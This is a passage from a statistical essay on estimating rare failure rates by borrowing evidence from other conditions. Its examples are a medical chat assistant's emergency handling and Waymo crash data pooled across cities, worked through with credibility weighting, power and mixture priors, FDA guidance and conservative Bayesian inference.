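The same thing could happen to the 200 emergencies. If a failed conversation is twice as likely as a successful one to reach the clinicians, an observed failure rate of 1% means a true rate of about 0.5%. If failed conversations are half as likely to reach them, perhaps because those patients stop replying, the true rate is about 2%. Evaluators can't tell from the grades alone which has happened. If the selection affects every class, pooling makes the problem worse, because the model shrinks its estimates toward an average that is also biased. Kawano and colleagues therefore recommend that evaluators draw a random sample, in which every case has a known chance of selection.

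### A class with no data

A hierarchical model produces an estimate even for a class that nobody has tested. Suppose no clinician has graded any conversation about a certain kind of poisoning. With n = 0, the posterior is the shared distribution, and for μ = 0.3% and K = 1,000 its 95% interval runs from 0.06% to 0.72%. This interval describes only the other conditions and assumes that this kind of poisoning is like them, so it is not a measurement of the failure rate for this poisoning.

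Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, faced a version of this problem in nearly 30,000 runs of AI agents on nine benchmarks. They could compare results across benchmarks only because some models, and some of the software that lets models use tools, appeared on more than one. Without such links, they note, a hierarchical prior still produces numbers, but the data can't confirm them. Adding more of the same data doesn't necessarily help. When the tests covered only two or three kinds of this software, even an unlimited number of extra tasks would have raised the reliability of the model rankings by less than 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. Similarly, grading another million conversations about sunburn would do very little to improve the poisoning estimate.

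Features can link an untested class to tested ones if the maker has measured them. For example, a regression on severity will predict a failure rate for poisoning once someone rates its severity. Kawano and colleagues consider it an open question when such predictions for untested classes are reliable. To check one, the maker would have to grade some conversations about poisoning.

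## Pooling crash data across cities: the Waymo case

When a robotaxi company enters a new city, its insurer must set a price before the cars have any record there, much as the assistant's maker must guess about an untested kind of poisoning. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (Jang, 2026) approaches this problem with credibility weighting and a hierarchical model. An operational design domain is the set of conditions in which a self-driving car is meant to operate. The data are 648 crashes that Waymo reported to the US road-safety regulator from June 2025 to April 2026, over about 116 million miles in four cities.

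Many of these crashes are trivial. Waymo says that in about 41% of its reported collisions, excluding those with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, both vehicles' speeds changed by less than 1 mph. Jang puts insurance claims at about 0.43 per million miles in an earlier period, less than a tenth of the rate of reported crashes.

### Recovering K from the published weights

| City | Miles (millions) | Crashes | Crashes per million miles | Weighted estimate | Credibility weight (Z) |
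|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 46.62 | 134 | 2.90 | 4.37 | 0.455 |
| San Francisco | 36.37 | 254 | 6.98 | 6.14 | 0.394 |
| Los Angeles | 25.72 | 186 | 7.23 | 6.11 | 0.315 |
| Austin | 7.29 | 74 | 10.15 | 6.12 | 0.115 |
| All four | 116.0 | 648 | 5.59 | | |

(Phoenix's crashes and miles actually give a rate of 2.87.)

Jang doesn't state the credibility constant, K, but it follows from the weights. Rearranging Z = m/(m + K) gives K = m(1 − Z)/Z, which for Austin is 7.29 × 0.885/0.115, or about 56 million miles. The other three cities give the same value. Waymo hadn't driven that far in any of the four, so each city's own record gets less than half the weight.

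Austin's estimate is 0.115 × 10.15 + 0.885 × 5.59, or about 6.1. That is level with the estimates for San Francisco and Los Angeles, even though Austin has by far the highest crash rate.

### What counts as noise

If Austin's true rate were 6.12 crashes per million miles, we would expect about 45 crashes in 7.29 million miles, but Austin had 74. If crashes occur independently at a steady rate, their number follows a Poisson distribution, and the chance of 74 or more at that rate would be below 1 in 10,000. Giving Austin such a low weight makes sense only if crash counts vary far more than a Poisson distribution allows.

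K is the within-city variance, W, divided by the between-city variance, V. Jang estimates W from the differences between software versions and quarters within each city. If Poisson noise were the only source of variation within cities, W would equal the average rate, 5.59. The table below applies Dean's formula for V to the city totals, as an illustration. The values in its last column are calculated backwards from K = 56.

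| | Poisson noise only | Noise implied by K = 56 |
|---|---|---|
| Within-city variance, W | 5.6 | 144 |
| Between-city variance, V | 7.8 | 2.6 |
| K (million miles) | 0.72 | 56 |
| Austin's weight | 0.91 | 0.115 |
| Austin's estimate | 9.7 | 6.1 |

The choice of noise changes Austin's estimate by more than half, and the right choice depends on which crash rate the insurer wants to estimate. Insurers usually want next year's rate, when the cars will run software that Waymo hasn't written yet. Past swings between versions and quarters help show how far that rate may move, so they belong in W. Poisson noise is about right for estimating Austin's rate during those eleven months, because any extra crashes caused by a software update are part of that rate.

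Still, a variance 26 times the Poisson value looks too high. About 99% of the crashes carry the same version label, and Jang does not explain how the miles were divided among versions. If the rare versions were assigned too many miles, their crash rates would come out too low and the main version's too high, and W would include these false differences.

### Austin's missing miles

The city mileages are estimates too. Jang divided Waymo's total mileage for the period among the cities in proportion to their shares of all the miles Waymo had driven up to December 2025. This method underestimates the mileage in any city where the service is growing quickly.

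Waymo had driven 3.22 million miles in Austin by June 2025, EVMagz reported, and 15.789 million by March 2026, according to Waymo. It therefore drove about 12.6 million miles there in nine months, well above the 7.29 million that Jang's table lists for eleven months. This means Waymo's crash rate in Austin was at most 5.9 per million miles. The same subtraction gives at most 6.8 for San Francisco, 5.3 for Los Angeles and 3.9 for Phoenix.

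With these mileages, Austin's weighted estimate is 5.8 under Poisson noise and 5.5 with K = 56, so the choice of noise model now makes little difference. The heavily pooled figure of 6.12 was also much closer to these estimates than Austin's apparent rate of 10.15. Extreme rates are often partly due to error, and pooling gives some protection even when the error is in the denominator.

### Borrowing from similar cities

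Plain credibility weighting treats cities as exchangeable, so a city with no record simply gets the average. Jang wants Boston to borrow more from San Francisco than from Phoenix. The model describes the logarithm of the crash rate as a baseline plus effects for six features of the driving (such as rain and the density of junctions), for the city, for the software version, and for the combination of city and version. It then links the city effects to one another:

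1. Divide the four cities, plus Miami, Boston and Denver, into 5,239 hexagons. Record each one's roads, junctions, population, land use and past crashes by human drivers.
2. Train a small neural network to give each hexagon 32 coordinates, so that hexagons with similar human crash rates lie close together.
3. Average the coordinates to get a position for each city.
4. Convert the distance d between two cities into a similarity, S = exp(−d²/2ℓ²). Identical cities have S = 1, and ℓ is set so that the median pair has S = 0.5.
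5. Assume that the correlation between two cities' effects equals S.

The function in step 4 is called a kernel. If San Francisco were the only city with a record, Boston's expected effect would be S times San Francisco's, and Boston's variance would shrink to 1 − S² times its earlier value. With S = 0.87, the expected effect would be 87% of San Francisco's, and the variance would fall to about a quarter of its earlier value. With several earlier cities, the formula also accounts for how similar they are to each other, so Phoenix and Austin (S = 0.91) don't count as two independent pieces of evidence.

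This approach to the reference class problem is attractive because nobody has to rule each city in or out of the class, but someone still has to decide what makes cities similar. Here the measure of similarity comes from crashes by human drivers. The city effects that the kernel shares between similar cities are also small. They run from −0.02 to 0.09, so even the largest raises a city's rate by only about 9%, and each has a standard deviation of about 0.44. Most of the modelled differences between cities must therefore come from the six features, and four cities are too few to estimate six coefficients reliably.

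### Forecasts for software that no car runs

Jang forecasts crash rates for three cities before any local driving. The last column of this table is a rough correction that is not in the original.

| City | Most similar city | Median forecast | 95% interval | Median with the main version's effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miami | San Francisco (0.80) | 0.68 | 0.045 to 11.3 | 4.2 |
| Boston | San Francisco (0.87) | 1.18 | 0.14 to 8.3 | 7.2 |
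| Denver | Austin (0.76) | 0.98 | 0.20 to 3.9 | 6.0 |

All three medians are far below all the rates in the data, which range from 2.90 to 10.15. Boston's forecast is about a sixth of the rate in San Francisco, the city Boston most resembles.

The three forecasts are too low because the formula for a new city adds the baseline, the features and the city effect but leaves out the software version. The main version has an effect of 1.81 on the logarithmic scale, which multiplies the crash rate by e^1.81, or about 6.1. The baseline alone gives about 1 crash per million miles, close to the three forecasts. Adding the version effect gives about 6.2, close to the observed average of 5.59.

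A version effect of zero describes an average version, in a distribution fitted to three labels. Waymo has no such software, so the forecast for Boston is a rate for driving that will never occur. An insurer who used it to price cars running the main version would charge about a sixth of what it needed to. The main version is not always the right one to assume, either. If Waymo launched in Boston with its sixth-generation system, whose fitted effect is −0.96, the median would be about 0.45, though that figure is very uncertain because it depends on a handful of crashes and on the unexplained split of miles.

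Jang argues that every software release changes the risk, so the Waymo systems of mid-2023 and mid-2024 are different risks to insure. On that view, a label that covers 99% of the crashes is a very coarse class, and an insurer would need miles and crashes for each release.

The omission also distorts the updating. Jang considers 0, 1 or 3 crashes in Boston's first million miles and treats 3 as a bad result, which raises the median from 1.18 to 2.19 crashes per million miles. At San Francisco's rate of 6.98, Boston would have only an 8% chance of 3 or fewer crashes.

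Denver has the narrowest interval of the three, but it gets a lot of snow. Waymo acknowledges that the cities where it operates have no appreciable snowfall, and the model's weather features cover only rain and fog. The calculation therefore could not have widened Denver's interval to allow for snow.

### Predicting a city left out of the data

To test the approach, Jang left out each city in turn, fitted several models to the other three, and recorded the logarithm of the probability that each model gave to the missing city's crash count. Totals closer to zero are better. A model with a single rate for all cities scored −133. A model with independent city effects scored −28, and three models with different similarity kernels scored about −30. The summary describes this as a win over "no pooling", but the losing model was complete pooling. (With no pooling at all, there would be no prediction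 for a missing city.)

Phoenix accounts for −87 of the single-rate model's total. The other three cities' average rate implies about 345 crashes in Phoenix, but there were 134. The model with independent effects gave that count a probability of about 0.3%, roughly what a uniform distribution over 320 possible counts would give. It did better mostly because it allowed for large differences between cities, and there is little sign that it could predict Phoenix's count precisely. The result is still useful to an insurer because it shows how wrong a price set confidently for the next city could be.

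The test can't show whether any kernel helps, so Jang simulated data in which city effects follow the learned similarities. With four cities and 648 crashes, about a quarter of the simulated tests still showed no advantage for the learned kernel over independent effects. More crashes from the same cities would not fix this, because the noise comes mainly from having only four city effects to compare. With about 40 crashes per city, the learned kernel needed about twelve cities to have an 80% chance of beating a kernel based on the raw features. That estimate assumes the learned kernel is correct, and more cities would be needed if it is only partly correct.

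### Human drivers on the same streets

Judging whether Waymo's cars are safer than people requires a reference class of human driving. A city's average human crash rate may be a poor one, because robotaxis concentrate on busy districts. Suppose people crash 2 times per million miles in the suburbs and 6 times downtown, and drive three-quarters of their miles in the suburbs. Their average is 3. A robotaxi that drives three-quarters of its miles downtown should be compared with 5, the human rate for that mix of miles. If it crashes 4 times per million miles, it crashes less often than people would on the same mix, even though its rate is above the city average.

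Chen, Scanlon and colleagues, who work at Waymo, made this correction in *Dynamic Benchmarks* (2024). They kept only crashes of passenger vehicles on surface streets, divided each county into map cells of about 1.27 square kilometres, and reweighted the human crash rates by Waymo's miles in each cell. The correction raised the human benchmark by 10% to 47% in San Francisco, depending on crash severity, and by 12% to 20% in the county around Phoenix. In Los Angeles, the change ranged from a 7% fall to a 34% rise.

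The benchmark also changes as the service grows. During early testing in San Francisco, Waymo drove in areas with human crash rates below the county average, but after the commercial launch its matched benchmark was more than 30% above that average, according to *Building Scientific Consensus on the Crash Safety Performance of Automated Driving Systems* by Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues. Comparing the later cars with a benchmark from the testing period would make them look worse than they are.

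Waymo publishes its crash rates alongside human-driver benchmarks matched by location. The data used here run through June 2026. The human injury rates include a correction for crashes not reported to the police.

| City | Miles (millions) | Injury crashes per million miles, Waymo | Same, human drivers | Serious-injury crashes per million miles, Waymo | Same, human drivers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
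| Phoenix | 92.1 | 0.56 | 1.95 | 0.01 | 0.10 |
| San Francisco | 82.4 | 0.67 | 6.71 | 0.02 | 0.39 |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 0.86 | 2.49 | 0.00 | 0.15 |
| Austin | 21.1 | 0.52 | 3.25 | 0.00 | 0.17 |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 0.81 | 6.44 | 0.00 | 0.22 |
| All five | 271.3 | 0.67 | 3.77 | 0.01 | 0.21 |

Overall, Waymo's cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than the benchmark and 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths. These benchmarks do not adjust for time of day. Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues added that adjustment in *Do time of day and day of week matter*, which covers 127 million miles driven through September 2025. People driving where and when Waymo does would crash 1.41 to 1.71 times as often as the average driver. Against that benchmark, Waymo had 82% fewer injury crashes and 90% fewer serious ones.

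The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers, found that Waymo had a smaller advantage in a different class of crashes. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, read the crash reports and kept those that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports 64 such crashes over about 50 million driverless miles, a rate 68% below that of human drivers. The rate was 76% lower in Phoenix and 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin, where Waymo had driven few miles, its rate was 4% higher than the human one.

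Waymo's advantage also varies with the kind of crash. Waymo counts 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at junctions, compared with the 404 predicted by the benchmark, and 88 front-to-rear injury crashes, compared with a predicted 169. These comparisons need mileage data, which the regulator doesn't require companies to report. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) instead compares the mix of crash types. This method covers every company but can't show how often any of them crashes.

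The city figures raise a doubt about the similarity kernel. Human drivers have injury crashes almost three times as often in San Francisco as in Los Angeles, yet Waymo's rate is lower in San Francisco. Five cities are too few to be sure, but a kernel trained on human crashes may be grouping cities by factors that affect Waymo's crash rate much less than the human rate.

The injury-crash rates also support pooling more strongly than the full set of reported crashes did. The rates and miles imply 183 injury crashes, and chance alone would produce a spread at least this large across the five cities about 18% of the time. Even with Poisson noise alone, Dean's formula gives K = 89 million miles, so Austin's own record gets a weight of 0.19, compared with 0.91 for all reported crashes using Jang's mileages.

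Across all five cities, Waymo's cars have had only about 3 serious-injury crashes, where the benchmark predicts 58. This is strong evidence that they have fewer such crashes than human drivers in the five cities combined, but the data from Atlanta alone are too sparse to show the same thing there. Waymo's cars have driven 8.6 million miles in Atlanta without a serious-injury crash, which gives a 95% upper bound of 0.35 per million miles, above the human rate of 0.22. A claim that they have fewer of these crashes than human drivers in Atlanta therefore relies on data from the other four cities.

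## Discounting evidence from different conditions

The claim about Atlanta gives a mile driven in Phoenix the same weight as a mile driven in Atlanta. An analyst who doubts this could count each Phoenix mile as a tenth of a mile. Credibility weighting and hierarchical models derive such discounts from differences among many classes. The assistant's maker has only two classes, so it must either choose a discount directly or state some weaker belief about how emergencies compare with ordinary use and work out what follows.

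### The power prior

Statisticians who run clinical trials often want to reuse earlier results, for example when they test a drug on children after adults have taken it for years. One of their tools is the power prior. It takes the likelihood of the old data, meaning the probability of those data at each possible failure rate r, and raises it to a power a between 0 and 1. For the assistant's ordinary record, the prior for r is proportional to

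π₀(r) × [r^1,000 × (1 − r)^999,000]^a,

where π₀ is the prior the analyst held before seeing any data. Multiplying both exponents by a gives the likelihood of a smaller record with the same failure rate. With a = 0.001, the million conversations count as 1,000, with 1 failure among them. Adding 200 clean emergencies makes 1 failure in 1,200, so the estimate is 0.083%, the same as credibility weighting gives with K = 1,000. The 95% upper bound falls from 1.5% to about 0.25%.

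Those figures assume that π₀ adds nothing to the counts. A flat π₀, which treats every failure rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely, acts like one extra failure and one extra success.

| Power | The ordinary record counts as | 95% bound, π₀ adds nothing | 95% bound, flat π₀ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 failures in 1,000,000 | 0.105% | 0.105% |
| 0.1 | 100 in 100,000 | 0.12% | 0.12% |
| 0.01 | 10 in 10,000 | 0.15% | 0.17% |
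| 0.001 | 1 in 1,000 | 0.25% | 0.39% |
| 0.0001 | 0.1 in 100 | 0.19% | 1.1% |
| 0 | nothing | undefined | 1.5% |

At a power of 0.0001, the two bounds differ more than fivefold, although many analysts treat the choice of π₀ as unimportant. With only a tenth of a failure borrowed and nothing added, the prior is concentrated near zero, as it was in credibility weighting when the assumed differences between classes were large.

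The 200 conversations are the same in every row, so the choice of power largely determines the conclusion. By Bühlmann's formula, a power of 0.001 implies that failure rates in different conditions typically lie within about 0.1 percentage points of the average. The maker could check this against earlier versions of the assistant or rival products, if anyone has graded enough of their emergency conversations. Otherwise, the power is a guess. Adjusting the power is also the wrong way to account for a belief that emergencies are harder, because the borrowed record has a failure rate of 0.1% at any power.

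### Priors that can drop the borrowed evidence

A power prior borrows the same amount whatever the new data look like. A robust mixture prior borrows less if the new data conflict with the old. It combines a component built from the old data with a vague one that ignores them, and *Including historical control data in simultaneous inference for pre-clinical multi-arm studies* (2026) describes the two as competing models, one for borrowing and one against. The weight on the vague component, w, expresses the analyst's scepticism. After the new data arrive it becomes

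w f_V / (w f_V + (1 − w) f_B),

where f_V and f_B are the probabilities of the new data under the vague component and the borrowed one. *Error-Controlled Borrowing from External Data Using Wasserstein Ambiguity Sets* (2026) gives a general version of this formula and shows that a severe conflict drives the weight toward 1.

Suppose the maker starts with 50% weight on each component, and the borrowed component puts the emergency failure rate very close to 0.1%. The table shows the new weight on the vague component for two choices of that component. One treats all rates as equally likely, and the other is a Beta(1, 99) distribution, which has a mean of 1%.

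| Failures in 200 emergencies | All rates equally likely | Average rate of 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.6% | 29% |
| 1 | 3% | 58% |
| 2 | 23% | 90% |

The first vague component is hardly sceptical, despite looking modest. It spreads its probability over rates such as 40% and 90%, which even a mediocre record rules out, so the borrowed component almost always ends up with more weight. After 2 failures, which is ten times the ordinary rate, the borrowed component still has 77% of the weight. *Information borrowing in Bayesian clinical trials* (2024) warns about this effect, and *On the interplay between prior weight and variance of the robustification component* (2025) notes that an extremely wide component can sustain borrowing even when the old and new data are wildly inconsistent.

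The second component makes the estimate respond sensibly to failures, but a clean record is still weak evidence that the rates are similar. Suppose the analyst gives equal probability to the assistant failing in emergencies at its ordinary rate and at five times that rate. After 200 clean emergencies, the higher rate still has a probability of about 31%. A few hundred clean trials always favour borrowing somewhat, and they can't reveal a conflict of that size, because only failures would. With the second component, the 95% bound after a clean record is 0.58%. With the first, it is about 0.105%, roughly what the maker would get by pooling all the data.

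### What the US drug regulator expects

The US Food and Drug Administration approves drugs partly on analyses of this kind. A study of Rebyota, a treatment for recurrent gut infections that the agency approved in 2022, formally incorporated data from an earlier trial. In January 2026 the agency set out its expectations in nonbinding draft guidance, *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drug and Biological Products*. Ji (2026), in *Regulatory Expectations for Bayesian Methods in Drug and Biologic Clinical Trials*, interprets the guidance as mainly calling for justification, especially of priors that borrow information from other data.

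Companies should explain why they need to borrow old data and why those data are relevant, including how recent they are and whether both studies measured the same thing in the same way. They should review all the relevant evidence, including contrary evidence, and describe the sources they left out. They should fix the method in advance, and in some cases the FDA sees an advantage in choosing it before anyone involved has seen the results to be borrowed. Simulations should cover a wide range of possible conflicts between old and new data. The final report should also give the results with more or less borrowing.

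The FDA recommends stating the prior's effective sample size, which is the number of patients whose data would carry as much information as the prior. With a power of 0.001, the assistant's prior carries as much information as 1,000 conversations, so five-sixths of the evidence about emergencies would come from other conversations. Readers would probably find that easier to judge than the power.

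According to the guidance, adult data used without a discount in a trial in children would often meet the criteria for success on their own, regardless of the children's results. Counting the million conversations at full weight would have the same effect. With 2 failures in 200 emergencies, a rate of 1%, the combined estimate would still be 0.100%.

When the old and new settings are expected to differ, the FDA mentions adding a bias term, which moves the centre of the prior and widens it. It suggests this when there is reliable evidence of the size of the bias, or when a bias is suspected. The assistant's maker has reason to suspect a bias but has no measurement of its size.

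### Conservative Bayesian inference

All of these priors assign a probability to every possible failure rate, which requires far more knowledge than anyone has. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) developed an early version of conservative Bayesian inference, which requires much less. An assessor states only a few beliefs that evidence can support. The method then finds the prior that gives the least confidence in the claim, among all priors consistent with those beliefs.

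Suppose an assessor is 90% confident that the assistant's failure rate in emergencies is at most 1 in 10,000, and has no other view. The maker wants to claim that it is at most 1 in 1,000, and the assistant has just handled 200 emergencies without a failure. The worst prior follows in three steps:

1. The 90% must lie somewhere between zero and 1 in 10,000. The clean record supports that range least if all 90% sits at the top, at exactly 1 in 10,000.
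2. The remaining 10% lies above 1 in 10,000. Any of it below 1 in 1,000 would help the claim, and any of it far above would be easy for a clean record to rule out. The worst place is just above 1 in 1,000.
3. The chance of 200 clean conversations is 98.0% at the first rate and 81.9% at the second. By Bayes' theorem, confidence in the claim is 0.9 × 0.980 / (0.9 × 0.980 + 0.1 × 0.819), or 91.5%.

No prior that fits the stated belief gives a lower figure. The assistant would need to handle about 830 emergencies without a failure to reach 95% confidence, compared with 2,995 for the bound that uses no prior.

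Still, the 200 conversations raised confidence by only 1.5 percentage points, from the assessor's initial 90% to 91.5%. An assessor who started at 50% would end at 54.5%. The initial 90% would also be hard to defend in this case, since it means believing that the assistant is probably at least ten times more reliable in emergencies than it is overall. *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2024) gives the Boeing 737 MAX and Fukushima as examples of how even expensive assessments can go wrong.

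If the assistant fails once, this method also reduces confidence in the claim to zero, because the worst prior puts the 90% at a failure rate of exactly zero, which the failure has ruled out. To avoid this, the assessor has to add a lowest credible failure rate above zero.

The method is conservative only in its choice of prior. Popov's objection that it uses a single rate for all conditions still applies, and other modelling choices can be wrong too. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, show that logs which record failures but not their type can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions, even when the assessor tries to use them cautiously. For the assistant, sending a user with indigestion to hospital and telling a user with a heart attack to rest might each be logged simply as a failure. *Demonstrating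 Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) extends the method to assessors who doubt that their tests are independent. Unless the system might be completely free of faults, a very long run of clean tests can eventually reduce confidence, because the assessor begins to suspect that the tests are correlated.

### "Proven in use" and the identical-conditions rule

Engineers often argue that a component is safe, or "proven in use", because it has worked well somewhere else. IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronic systems, allows this argument only if the system and its conditions of use are both identical to the earlier ones. Under that rule, the million ordinary conversations would not count as evidence about emergencies, and after each update to the assistant, its record in earlier emergencies would not count either.

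Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021), in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety, from Generalised Claims of Improvement*, find the rule too strict. They accept that a small change can ruin a system's reliability, but say this is rare, so evidence from before the change is still relevant, though somewhat less so. They replace "identical" with "no worse". An assessor who has evidence from an old situation A and wants to make a claim about a new situation B states a probability, φ, that the failure rate in B is no higher than in A.

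They describe several kinds of evidence that could support a high φ:

- Engineers built B to the same specification as A with better methods. This says something about systems built in those two ways, but either system could be unusually good or bad for its kind.
- B is A with some known faults removed. Repairs occasionally introduce new faults, and the record of past repairs shows how often.
- B is A with an independent safety monitor that can step in. The cases where B fails should then be a subset of those where A fails.
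- The system is the same, but B contains fewer of the inputs known to cause trouble for products of this type.

*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) applies the last idea to a self-driving car that has a clean record in winter and will now drive in summer. In the paper's example, adverse scenarios make up 14% of winter driving and 9% of summer driving, and these figures are used to motivate a φ of 90%. The direction of the argument is reasonable, but 90% can't be derived from the two percentages. Summer could also have fewer hazards overall but include a new one that the car handles badly.

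### Stress testing

Evidence from a harder setting can support a claim about an easier one, and Salako and colleagues make the reasoning precise. Let qᵢ be the failure rate on inputs of type i, and let tᵢᴬ and tᵢᴮ be the shares of that type in the test and in real use. If the test gives larger shares to the types with higher failure rates, then

Σ tᵢᴮqᵢ ≤ Σ tᵢᴬqᵢ,

so the failure rate in real use is no higher than in the test. This is the weighted average from the operational profile again. With the assistant's spring failure rates of 0.05%, 0.30% and 1%, a test that divides its cases equally among minor complaints, long-term illness and emergencies has an average failure rate of 0.45%, while real use has 0.10%. A good result on that test is cautious evidence about real use.

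The inequality requires that test inputs within each type resemble real ones, so that the qᵢ stay the same, and that testers know which types are harder. Testers can realistically know this for hardware with known physical limits. For software faults, they know only which types have tended to cause more failures in earlier systems, and in that case Salako and colleagues claim the inequality only for expected failure rates. Testers of language models mostly have only this weaker kind of knowledge.

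The assistant's long record comes from easier conditions, so it can't give the maker an upper bound on the failure rate in emergencies. The maker could get one by stress testing the assistant on cases harder than a typical emergency, such as those in which the user is confused, misspells the symptoms or mentions the important one last. If the assistant handled 299 of these without a failure, the 95% upper bound of 1% on its failure rate would also apply to real emergencies, provided that the test cases really were harder and otherwise realistic.

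### When confidence in "no worse" helps

Suppose the maker has run such a test, and an assessor is 95% confident that the failure rate in real emergencies is no higher than in the test. The assessor also has 90% confidence, for each setting separately, that the rate is at most 1 in 10,000. The formula in Salako and colleagues then gives the lowest possible confidence that the rate in real emergencies is at most 1 in 1,000, after 200 clean real emergencies and various numbers of clean hard tests:

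| Clean hard tests | Confidence in the claim |
|---|---|
| 0 | 91.5% |
| 1 | 91.1% |
| 1,000 | 93.1% |
| 2,200 | 93.6% |
| 10,000 | 88% |
| 30,000 | 50% |

Good news from the hard tests lowers confidence at first, then raises it a little, then destroys it. The worst prior, which has four parts, explains why:

- 85% on a rate of 1 in 10,000 in both settings
- 5% on a rate just above 1 in 1,000 in both settings
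- 5% on an assistant that fails every hard test but does well in real emergencies
- 5% on an assistant that never fails a hard test but fails just over 1 in 1,000 real emergencies

The first clean test rules out the possibility that the assistant fails every hard test. That possibility had supported the claim, so confidence falls. The next couple of thousand clean tests make it unlikely that the failure rate is just above 1 in 1,000 in both settings, so confidence rises. After that, clean tests mostly support the possibility that the assistant is perfect on tests but inadequate in reality.

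Salako and colleagues expect readers to object that nobody believes in such a system. They reply that the stated beliefs don't rule it out, so the assessor should look for further evidence that does, or for a mistake in how the beliefs were written down. The suspicion is less far-fetched for AI systems. If a maker trains its assistant on cases much like the test, the assistant could get a perfect score and still have a mediocre record with patients.

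Raising φ, say from 60% to 80%, changes nothing if the assessor remains less confident in "no worse" than in the 1-in-10,000 target, because φ then drops out of the formula. In the paper's nuclear protection system example, a higher φ adds more when confidence in the target is 70% than when it is 90%. In its self-driving examples, where the claim is one fatal accident or fewer per 100 million miles, a clean record in A is most useful at around 500 million miles, and a longer one reduces confidence. Salako and colleagues warn that assessors must not pick whichever form of belief gives the best result, which they call "an unethical and dangerous practice".

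Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Salako and Strigini (2022), in *Arguing safety of an improved autonomous vehicle from safe operation*, remove the odd behaviour by strengthening the assumption. They require the 95% to hold whatever the true failure rate in A turns out to be, a condition they call unconditional improvement. An added safety monitor might justify this, since it should help a good system as well as a bad one. More clean evidence from A then only raises confidence in B, up to a limit of

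φ(1 − ε)^n / [φ(1 − ε)^n + (1 − φ)(1 − p)^n],

where n is the number of clean trials in B, ε is the 1-in-10,000 target and p is the claimed 1 in 1,000. That is the earlier calculation with φ in place of the assessor's 90%. With φ at 95% and 200 clean emergencies, the limit is 95.8%, so not even an endless clean record in the old setting can take the claim much beyond the assessor's confidence that the new setting is no worse.

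### Building confidence in steps

A maker that can't demonstrate a low failure rate in advance could let the assistant handle a few emergencies under supervision and expand its use if nothing goes wrong. In *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation*, Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022) calculate how fast that expansion can be. They work out how much further the system can operate before the chance of any accident passes a set limit, rather than estimating its long-run failure rate.

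The assessor supplies only the prior probability that the system has no dangerous faults. Under worst-case assumptions about everything else, the number of further emergencies the system can face within a given risk limit is proportional to the number it has already handled without failure. If the limit is a 5% chance of any failure over those further emergencies, then after 200 clean ones the maker could plan for 600 more with a prior of 90%, 200 more with 82%, or 40 more with 50%.

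Nobody should give a language model a high chance of being faultless. Bishop and colleagues allow a very low failure rate to stand in for faultlessness, provided the rate hardly matters over the period in question. At a rate of 1 in 100,000, the chance of a failure in the next 600 emergencies is 0.6%, which is small enough. The substitute works less well over longer periods because the chance of at least one failure grows.

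Expansion also uses up the horizon more quickly. With a multiple of three and a fixed number of users, one year without failures would give three more safe years. If use grows steadily from zero, the multiple in calendar time is √(3 + 1) − 1 = 1, so the same year would give only one. Any failure cancels the horizon completely, which Bishop and colleagues consider appropriate early on. For a chat assistant, clinicians therefore have to review every emergency in the trial period, because an unnoticed failure would extend the horizon.

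The calculation assumes that neither the system nor its use changes. After an update, the maker may keep counting the old version's clean record if it can show convincingly that the update did not reduce safety. Any error in the estimate should then be on the pessimistic side. The same applies to a change in conditions, and Bishop and colleagues warn against using a summer record to predict winter driving. So the maker can extrapolate from 200 emergencies to 600, but not from a million minor complaints to the first emergency, unless it can argue that the system is no more likely to fail in emergencies.

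### Are emergencies no worse than ordinary use?

Most of the good arguments for "no worse" compare two versions of a system on the same inputs. For example, adding a monitor that recognises chest pain may well make the new assistant at least as safe as the old one in emergencies, but this doesn't show that the assistant handles chest pain as well as it handles a rash. That second comparison keeps the system the same and changes the inputs, so the argument needs evidence that the new inputs are easier.

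The evidence often suggests that failures are more common in high-stakes conditions. Emergencies are rare, so the developer has fewer examples to learn from, and frightened people leave out details. The models that Tunctürk and colleagues tested failed only on chemicals with several hazard statements. But many emergencies have one simple right answer, which is to call an ambulance, and a careful developer may have trained the assistant harder on emergencies than on anything else. Checking either argument requires grading emergencies, and the developer wanted to borrow evidence because it had graded so few.

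The formulas for "no worse" also assume a clean record in the old setting, and the assistant has 1,000 failures in ordinary use. That record does establish the ordinary failure rate as 0.1%, almost exactly. If φ is the assessor's confidence that emergencies are no worse than that, the single-rate method gives the lowest possible confidence in three claims after 200 clean emergencies:

| φ | Rate at most 0.1% | At most 0.5% | At most 1% |
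|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 20% | 40% |
| 50% | 50% | 69% | 86% |
| 90% | 90% | 95% | 98% |

The first column of results does not change. In the worst case, the rest of the probability is on failure rates just above 0.1%, which no number of clean trials can distinguish from 0.1%. A maker that wants to claim its system is "as safe in emergencies as in ordinary use" therefore ends with the same confidence in that claim as it started with.

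A weaker belief would be easier to defend. An assessor who has seen emergency and ordinary failure rates for a dozen similar systems might be 90% confident that the emergency rate is at most ten times the ordinary rate, which here means at most 1%. After 200 emergency conversations without a failure, the assessor can be 98.6% confident that the emergency rate is at most 2%. The 200 conversations alone give a 95% upper bound of 1.5%, so in this case the million ordinary conversations add very little.

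## When high stakes change how the system behaves

The assessor who believed that the assistant fails in emergencies at most ten times as often as in ordinary use was setting a limit on a single ratio. Call it k:

emergency failure rate = k × ordinary failure rate

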